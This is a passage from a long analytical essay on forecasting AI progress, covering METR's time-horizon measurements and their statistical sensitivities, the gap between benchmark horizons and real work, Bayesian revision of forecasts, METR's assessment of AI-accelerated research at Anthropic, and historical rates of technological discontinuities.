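where k is a constant. If this holds, and AI models master tasks that are harder by the same amount every year, the time horizon grows exponentially. The straight line on METR's logarithmic plot would then partly reflect how people slow down on hard tasks. METR's results also look much less dramatic in other units. Each doubling of a model's horizon goes with roughly six more percentage points of tasks completed, so a steady rise in the share of tasks corresponds to exponential growth in hours.

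The choice of measuring scale doesn't matter for some forecasts. Employers pay for work by the hour, so someone who wants to know when AI will complete month-long tasks has good reason to think in hours. Changing the units of a given curve also doesn't change the date at which it passes a given level. Units cause problems when a forecaster chooses a curve because it is straight, or treats a bend as evidence that AI itself has changed.

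### From successes to hours

METR's choices of method also affect its horizons. In the S-shaped curve it fits to each model's results, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, the fitting program penalized large values of β by mistake, which made every curve too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, making the trend slightly too steep. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and the best horizons have doubled eight or nine times since 2023, so the effect on the doubling time is only around 4%.

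In a research note that month, METR examined what else could move the estimates and found that failures on very easy tasks had a surprisingly large effect. A steep curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a one-minute task, so even one such failure makes the fitting program choose a noticeably flatter curve. Flattening the curve raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

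METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. One capped the chance of success at 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others used curves with thicker tails or no fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. The table compares this spread with the effects of other changes to the analysis of recent models.

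| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Another reasonable success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others | Lower for many models |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower | Smaller effect |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower (0% to 60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0% to 50%) |

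The second row concerns the 34 of METR's 228 tasks that are public. Opus 4.6's drop comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning research problems on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The last row reflects uncertainty about how long the tasks take. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks that look longest are probably shorter than they look, which makes the strongest models seem more capable than they are. Most of these alternatives stay within METR's published uncertainty ranges, which often extend a factor of two in each direction and mainly reflect the choice of tasks.

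METR compared curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting each model's results on it. A curve with the same slope, β, for every model predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must have the same doubling time.

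The shared slope also weakens the earlier case for a hyperbola, which depends on models' slopes falling to the human value. If all models share one slope, the gap between it and the human slope stays constant, and steady gains in ability produce exponential rather than hyperbolic growth.

### Levels are less certain than trends

An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that some people fail is probably longer than the successful attempts suggest. The doubling time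 changed by less than 10% in every variation. One bias that ErnestScribbler could not test might matter more. If METR's harder tasks had stronger testers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks, which would distort the slope.

Changing the tasks affects the trend more than changing the curve. When METR replaced its first set of tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which makes the projected horizon 2.2 times as long after two years. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR attributes most of these shifts to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

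### Are equal multiples equal gains?

On METR's logarithmic plot, going from three minutes to 30 looks like the same achievement as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked whether AI models find the two steps equally hard. The two Berkeley statisticians reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. They kept the shared slope but replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, f, estimated from the data:

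log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log₂ t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and f can be any function that never decreases as t increases. In a fuller version, individual tasks and groups of similar tasks can also be easier or harder than their length suggests. Both versions predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope curve.

Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about two. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. It is therefore much easier for a model to extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, was already close in ability to models whose horizons were several times as long.

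Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth that METR observed. The method does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it does not impose a trend over time. Their result affects how to interpret that growth, because steady progress could look like a burst where the curve is flat and a small gain in ability produces a large gain in hours.

The flat range does not explain the recent speedup, however. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025, the horizon grew from about four minutes to 110, doubling about every five months, and more than half of those doublings fell within the flat range. From o3 to Opus 4.6, it doubled in a little under four months on average, entirely above that range, where each doubling requires more ability. If these estimates are roughly right, growth in ability sped up by more than growth in the horizon did.

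### Why two measures might bend together

The ECI and the time horizon both started rising faster around 2024. A change in the tests could have caused both speedups even if underlying progress had continued at the same pace, so one does not necessarily confirm the other.

For the ECI, the possible cause is the many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning that researchers released from 2024 on. Reasoning models are strongest in these areas. In the ECI's fit, benchmarks from this period have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, which means that they separate models more sharply. The method estimates those slopes together with the models' abilities, so it should be able to tell sharper tests from better models, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. If that assumption is wrong, some of the advantage of testing models on their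 strengths may appear as faster general progress. The mix of benchmarks certainly affects how models rank, since Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but behind it on software.

METR's tasks might have a similar division between the short ones and the rest. Of the 228 tasks, 66 are very short, with little more than one step each, while most of the others require many steps in a row. Suppose a model's reliability on each step rises from 95% to 98%. Its success rate rises by three percentage points on one-step tasks, but from 36% to 67% on 20-step tasks, by the same arithmetic that makes exact-match scores jump. As the best models mastered the short tasks, the same improvement in per-step reliability could have begun to add more to their scores.

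WeirdML shows no speedup, which fits this explanation because it is a single benchmark whose mix of tests didn't change in the same way. But developers also hadn't focused on its unusual setting, which explains the result equally well. Nguyen and Fithian measured a distortion in the opposite direction, at least for the time horizon. Running models from before and after 2024 on one fixed set of tasks, with difficulties spread evenly over a wide range, would be a better test than comparing two indexes whose contents changed. Without such a test, the agreement between the ECI and METR is weaker evidence of acceleration than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

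### When models outgrow the tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks used for the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but none was longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its uncertainty range was very wide. METR staff called the measurement "extremely noisy," and METR's David Rein insisted that they were serious, according to Understanding AI.

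When few tasks are near a model's limit, one result can change its estimated horizon a lot. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models at the time. Suppose a model succeeds at seven of 14 tasks of about the same length, so that length is its 50% horizon. With a β of 1, eight successes instead of seven would raise the estimate by a third, and nine would raise it by 80%. This example exaggerates the effect because tasks outside the range also limit how far the real estimate moves, but they limit it less as the model nears the end of the set.

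Adding harder tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. In early 2026, Cotra doubted that her METR colleagues could create enough new software tasks to measure the best agents' horizons through the end of the year.

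Other task sets have the same problem. *Think Fast* measures time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all of the tasks, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place its 50% horizon between eight minutes and an hour. Even the low end is above the seven minutes that *Think Fast* forecast for 2028.

METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in the November 20, 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. The Information reported a new doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. That is just inside the 95% interval of 107 to 161 days around METR's earlier estimate, so the new figure supports continued fast growth but is weak evidence of a further speedup.

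The human times for longer tasks also involve more guesswork, since Faisal reports that most of them are estimates. Errors that grow with task length would change the slope of the curve. If METR judged hour-long tasks correctly but overestimated week-long ones by a factor of two, apparent growth from one hour to 40 hours would really be growth from one hour to 20, and an apparent doubling time of 3.6 months would really be about 4.4 months.

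Judgment is harder still to put on the same scale. METR's staff rejected every evaluation of AI that models designed for them, but they rated the attempts of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," according to Faisal. A year earlier, they had rated every model clearly below it. The ratings have improved, but the bar is evidently lower than the standard for work METR would use. There are also too few tasks of this kind to fit a useful trend. Sayash Kapoor, a critic of strong claims about scaling, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that the models were weak at them, Newsroom America reports.

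### Benchmark horizons and real work

There is also a dispute over how far a horizon on METR's tasks applies to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. He estimated that the horizon on real tasks at 80% success was about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Benchmark horizons were 41 and 33 times as long, and the projections in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long.

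In a blog post that week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set. This agrees with the direction of Naam's result, but the ratios depend on Naam's calculation. Naam estimated the benchmark time horizons by converting the models' ECI scores, not from METR's measurements of these models, and got about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. Nine hours is plausible for a leading OpenAI model. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours and its 80% horizon is between a sixth and a quarter of that, as for earlier models, the 80% horizon is between seven and ten hours. But the result changes a lot with the choice of model. When Naam used the best model available on September 1 instead of matching each company's model, the benchmark horizon became 26.7 hours and the ratios rose to 133 and 177.

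Naam's critics objected that the ECI might be the wrong starting point. Because horizons grow exponentially with ECI scores, a modest error in the score changes the estimated hours by a large factor. The critics also suggested that Anthropic, which has published less about its internal use, might be far ahead. Even if it is, the gap at the other two companies could remain.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR checks that its tasks have solutions, while employees may ask for things that nobody could do with the information given. If 10% of real tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. With a β of 1, that alone halves the 80% horizon. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can reach 80% at any task length. A comparison at 50% success would be less sensitive to impossible tasks.

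METR had long warned of such a gap. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and a factor of 33 or 41 is well within that range. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, and agents do worse when people judge the whole result instead. METR also measures tasks by how long they take people who know little about the project. On tasks from METR's own code, staff who knew the code worked about ten times as fast as outside contractors. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by how long their own employees take, a difference of that size would shrink Naam's ratios to roughly three to four.

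Tests that give leading models real work provide better evidence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Training may contribute to this gap between ECI rank and performance on real work. As *How to game the METR plot* points out, many of METR's longer tasks involve cybersecurity contests and machine learning, which OpenAI has openly targeted in training its Codex models.

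A constant gap would mean a delay in the forecast. Closing a gap of 33 or 41 times takes a little over five doublings, which is about a year and a half at 3.6 months each or three years at seven months. A widening gap would be more serious, because it would mean that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly than the projections. Naam argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. Faisal relays Naam's estimate that the gap has roughly tripled since June. But a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows only 2.2 times in four months. Unless performance on real work got worse, part of the widening must come from projections that rose faster than METR's trend.

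## Revising a forecast when the pace changes

When a new result misses the forecast, the forecaster can treat the miss as noise, refit the curve, give old data less weight, add a break in the trend, or build a new model that includes a cause the old one left out. Each choice leads to a different forecast, and the forecaster often has to decide before there is enough evidence to choose well. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had to make this choice after an outside estimate that was very unlikely under its own model.

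### Five responses to a miss

A miss is probably noise if it lies within the usual scatter and the next results return to the curve. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered a single surprising model, Claude Mythos Preview. On AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's ECI, the model seemed to make six months of progress in about two, but outside estimates placed it on trend on the ECI itself. Todd listed four possible explanations, each with different implications for later models.

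| Explanation | What to expect next |
|---|---|
| A fluke | Scores return to the old trend |
| An unusually large increase in training compute | The gain remains, but the fast pace does not |
| General skills that help with tasks of any length | Progress on long tasks keeps accelerating |
| AI making researchers much more productive | Progress keeps accelerating, and separate measures of research productivity rise too |

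Todd found the first two most plausible, partly because researchers did not seem productive enough for the fourth. He cited an estimate that AI had multiplied their productivity by about 1.6, which would multiply the pace of overall progress by only about 1.2. He advised watching whether the next one or two big releases also beat the trend.

If several results miss the forecast in the same direction but the same type of curve still fits, refitting its constants is usually enough. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) did this for the AI Futures Project in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had assumed that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. After METR revised its tasks and tested new models, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software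 engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. But he had also cut the 80% time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That judgment is harder for others to check than the new doubling time, which they can compare with METR's data. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that both men moved their forecasts earlier by about a year and a half.

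Giving old data less weight makes sense when they come from training methods that developers no longer use. A forecaster can drop everything before a certain date or let each result's weight halve every year, so that a three-year-old result counts an eighth as much as a new one. The forecast depends heavily on the period chosen. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He concluded that progress had become somewhat, but not much, faster.

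Dropping old data makes a forecast more sensitive to each new result. Suppose a straight line fits ten evenly spaced results exactly, and the eleventh lies one unit above it. Refitting the line to all eleven raises the forecast ten steps ahead by about 0.8 units, while refitting it to the last five raises it by 2.6. The five-result forecast adjusts sooner if the pace really has changed, but it is more than three times as far off if the eleventh result was a fluke.

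Adding a break to the trend is the better choice when the old line still fits the earlier results well and several new results follow a different line. The case for a break is stronger if something happened at about the right time to explain the change, such as the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

A new cause belongs in the model when evidence other than the surprising curve supports it. *Bio Anchors*, Cotra's 2020 forecast, estimated how much training compute human-level AI would need. Three years later, the researcher Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would improve itself. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. A model with such a cause can predict a pace not seen in past data, but the forecaster has little data for estimating how strong that cause is.

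### How much one surprise should count

Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how far to shift belief between curves. The forecaster multiplies each curve's prior probability by the probability of the observation under that curve, then divides by the sum of these products over all the curves. If a forecaster puts 90% on the old trend and 10% on a faster one, then sees a result that had a 4% chance under the old trend and a 50% chance under the faster one, the probability of the faster trend rises to about 58%.

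| Curve | Probability before | Chance of the result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 90% | 4% | 0.036 | 42% |
| Faster trend | 10% | 50% | 0.050 | 58% |

After one result, the faster trend becomes more likely than the old one, but the old one remains quite likely. A second, independent result of the same kind would raise the probability of the faster trend to about 95%. In practice, results from successive models are rarely independent, so the increase would be smaller.

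Bayes' rule compares only the curves the forecaster has included. Suppose a new result had a 0.1% chance under the old trend and a 1% chance under a faster one. A forecaster who had given the faster trend a 10% probability would raise it to about 53%, even though the result was very unlikely under that trend too. A careful forecaster would suspect that both curves were wrong.

One remedy is to reserve some probability for models nobody has thought of yet. Suppose the forecaster had started with 85% on the old trend, 10% on the faster one and 5% on "something else," and had given "something else" a 20% chance of producing such a result. Its probability would now be about 84%. The 20% is a guess, since an unspecified model makes no exact predictions. But if the forecaster had reserved nothing, no evidence could have raised that probability above zero, and all the belief would still be split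 between two curves that had failed.

Once the reserve becomes large, the forecaster should widen the range and look for a missing cause before fitting the listed curves again.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

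They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true ratio near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is the AECI, which had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since then, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The ratio of the two rates is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

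That interval does not account for other ways of analyzing the data. METR tried other reasonable choices, including different ways of estimating how hard the tests were, and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

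Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. The unreleased internal models rule out that reading, and adding the newest of them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the faster pace. Its staff guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup by October 2026, but thought that other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. One researcher told METR that coding an idea and getting the experiment to run used to take a day or two, and that AI made it worthwhile to try more ideas. 凤凰网 reports that some employees gave AI agents ten ideas at a time to build and test. AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its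 own to the most important parts of model training, though the researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which depended on removed material.

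Bot Mutiny lists the main omissions as estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. 凤凰网 reports that the evidence against training compute as the cause is also missing. Readers can examine the AECI curve and judge whether it bends, but these omissions leave them little basis for checking how much of the bend AI caused. The forecasts that followed depend heavily on that share.

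The missing evidence would not have settled the question. METR acknowledged that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain. METR received free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no other payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

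Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

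An estimate is weaker evidence if it might be wrong. In the Bayesian example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an assessor would report a large speedup even if none had occurred. The probability of such a report is then 13.6% under the old trend (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10) and 55% under the faster trend. After the report, the probability of the faster trend rises to only 31%, instead of 58%. This correction is especially important for unlikely claims, because false reports of them can easily outnumber true ones.

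### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecast

In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published less than three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already begun to rely less on METR's time horizon because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. They preferred to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimated how quickly the part of the uplift above 1 was doubling and extended that trend to the level of an Automated Coder. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

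On 10 November the group published a very different forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. A simple calculation gets close to this figure. METR's ratio of 1.9 is an increase of 90%, and 80% of that is 72%, which gives a ratio of 1.72. The same calculation gives 1.24 if the true ratio is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3.

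Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more in November 2026. When the group used its model to roughly reproduce *AI 2027*, the speedup did not reach 1.7 until about April 2027. Actual progress on that measure was therefore about five months ahead of the scenario. On a broader set of measures, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated progress at 65% of the scenario's pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and later at 75%.

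The group mainly wanted to know when a *superhuman AI researcher* would arrive, which it defined as an AI so capable that a company would rather have only such AIs than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The AI would need to code and have research taste, the judgment to choose promising experiments and interpret their results. The group presented several simple extrapolations alongside its full model.

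| Method | What it extends | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of improvement, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | How much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing research speedup that each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
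| Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop, assumed strong enough to sustain itself through better software | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered full model | Simulations with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method's date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its constants. The fourth method gives December if staff have reported their uplift accurately, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier and the whole speedup has happened since. The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late, but staff may also exaggerate their uplift. Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods use Anthropic's data from the same short period, and an error in that data could shift several dates together.

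Filtering is a form of Bayesian updating. The full model runs many simulations with different constants, and each run produces a possible history of AI progress. The group discarded the runs that did not match METR's estimate for November and looked at when the remaining ones reached a superhuman researcher. Of 10,000 runs from Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 400 would have had a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. In the surviving runs, AI usually had good research taste already in September 2026, typically about as good as a median human researcher's. Automation also sped up later progress in these runs, so they gave an earlier date than the straight line did.

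The group then added a second condition, a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, and the forecast moved later. The November value alone had fixed the level of the speedup but not how fast it was growing. Many of the runs that reached 1.7 in November had climbed steeply to get there, and the May condition removed those that had climbed too fast. For example, in a run with a speedup of only 1.1 in May, the part above 1 grew sevenfold by November, from 0.1 to 0.7, doubling about every two months. In a run that started from 1.2, it grew 3.5-fold, doubling every 3.3 months. Three more months of growth at those rates would bring the first run to about 2.9 and the second to about 2.3. Evidence that AI was already helping in the spring therefore lowers the growth forecast for the following year.

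The filtered runs are the extreme cases of a model that had just made a bad prediction. As the Bayesian example shows, filtering changes the weights of the runs but not the model's equations. If the model lacks an important cause, the remaining runs may match the November data for the wrong reason and predict later data badly. The simpler extrapolations provide some protection because they do not depend on the full set of equations.

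Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the model's constants and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates concerns the coding speedup from AI that is close to the level of an Automated Coder. A forecaster who expects most of the speedup to come after coding is fully automated will miss an earlier one. In May, METR (2026) had found that an Anthropic risk report similarly overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

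All the group's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the forecast should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than as a serious possibility.

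### When progress feeds its own cause

Extending a capability trend over time assumes that its inputs, such as compute and research labor, keep growing much as before. Once AI does a large share of the research, research labor depends on how capable AI already is, so it can no longer be predicted from the date alone. Data from years when AI contributed little to research also contain almost no information about how strong this feedback will be.

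More feedback doesn't necessarily make progress keep accelerating, because new ideas also become harder to find. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) therefore separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's findings. The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even if the supply of compute stays fixed. He sees strong evidence for the first, because AI is already better at research than he had thought and is improving faster, but only moderate evidence for the second.

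Davidson breaks the feedback into three stages. Better AI provides more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, and each later doubling needs 1.6 times as much research effort as the one before. If experiments are a bottleneck, quadrupling labor with the same compute might only double research effort.

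| Growth in labor with each doubling | Compute for experiments | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | No bottleneck | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 2 times | Bottleneck | 12 months | 13.6 | 15.4 | 17.4 |
| 4 times | Bottleneck | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

The first and third rows follow the same hyperbola. The second slows down, although AI adds as much labor as in the first. Someone who had seen only the first doubling could not tell these cases apart.

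Davidson changed his mind most about the first stage, because a moderate rise in ECI scores had recently brought a large increase in research labor. He thinks the third stage is a little stronger than he had believed, since some progress, including the gains from reinforcement learning, came more easily than expected. He still considers compute bottlenecks plausible in the second stage. They may begin to matter only at higher levels of automation, and some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs than existing chips allow. He is still unsure whether a self-sustaining acceleration will occur. If it doesn't, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

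### The case for bottlenecks

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding, so the public debate relies on indirect arguments about how much AI is helping researchers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labor it would take to double the pace of overall progress. Training compute contributes to progress but its growth has not sped up, so algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a factor of two to three. Improving them takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Since ideas also become harder to find as progress accelerates, she arrives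 at about ten times. This means researchers would do ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many colleagues. Staff at Anthropic had reported a speedup of about 12 times.

That agreement is weak support. The 12 comes from informal polls in which employees answered with emoji reactions on Slack. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that even a factor of seven would have absurd consequences. His figures imply that making every researcher seven times faster is worth as much as having 49 times as many researchers. Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than stop using leading AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its compute to use the best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli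 calculates that this AI speeds up labor by a factor of about 1.3 and overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12. But the comparison leaves out any speedup GPT-5.2 already provided, so it underestimates the total effect of AI.

Tadepalli's stronger objection is that faster growth in the compute researchers use for experiments may have caused part of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more compute for experiments. He cites a model in which experiment compute at twice its trend level would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no change in AI's help. Multiplying that by the effect he derived from OpenAI's survey gives nearly 1.4. This would account for METR's ratio with all developers included, but not for the 1.9 at Anthropic.

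Davidson takes the recent speedup as evidence against the strictest bottleneck views, on which faster labor makes little difference unless experiment compute speeds up as well. He assumes that only labor accelerated, but if Anthropic also greatly increased its compute for experiments, the speedup would be compatible with those views. Published figures for that compute would do more to resolve the disagreement than another survey of employees.

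Code output provides some separate evidence. Suppose programmers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and all useful code requires both in equal measure. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their output, because the other work would take as long as before. Kwa, who led METR's original study of time horizons, analyzed Anthropic's report that its code output had risen about eightfold. He stresses that the analysis is his own and that some METR colleagues disagree with it. An increase that large is hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck, unless much of the extra code is of little use. Researchers may be testing many more ideas without finding good ones much more often.

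Google DeepMind's return to the front in late 2026 gives Tadepalli another reason to doubt that help from AI determines which company leads. Six months earlier, its public models had been well behind, and its reported automation of research looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. This is only modest evidence because, as Tadepalli acknowledges, companies may have stronger models they have not released.

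A superhuman AI researcher does not necessarily lead straight to AI that outperforms experts in every field. Tadepalli points out that many people with later forecasts expect a bottleneck at this step, because developers would have to gather data from fields outside AI research. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research on well-specified tasks, so even with a perfect estimate of that speedup, a forecaster would not know how long the later step will take.

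## How often trends break, and how past extrapolations fared

Large jumps away from a trend are rare in the history of technology, so a steady trend deserves some trust. AI forecasts have a weaker record. For several of the best-documented ones, the outcome fell outside the stated range, usually because progress was faster than expected.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last revised substantially in 2020, covers 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate:

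jump = (new value − last value) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the last value

Suppose a measure has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If an invention now raises it to 800, that is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in only five years, a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value plainly fell outside it.

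| | All jumps of ten years or more | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |

About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump at some point. That share is a loose upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps. Even in these trends, only about 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those would pass a stricter test, as its author supposes, the share is 4 of 50, or 8%.

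Some of the jumps happened because a technology crossed a threshold (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liners. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed did not count toward the record until they could fly far enough to cross. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to beat the old record by a wide margin. Someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump. An AI benchmark that gives credit only for a complete, working result can hide steady gains in the same way.

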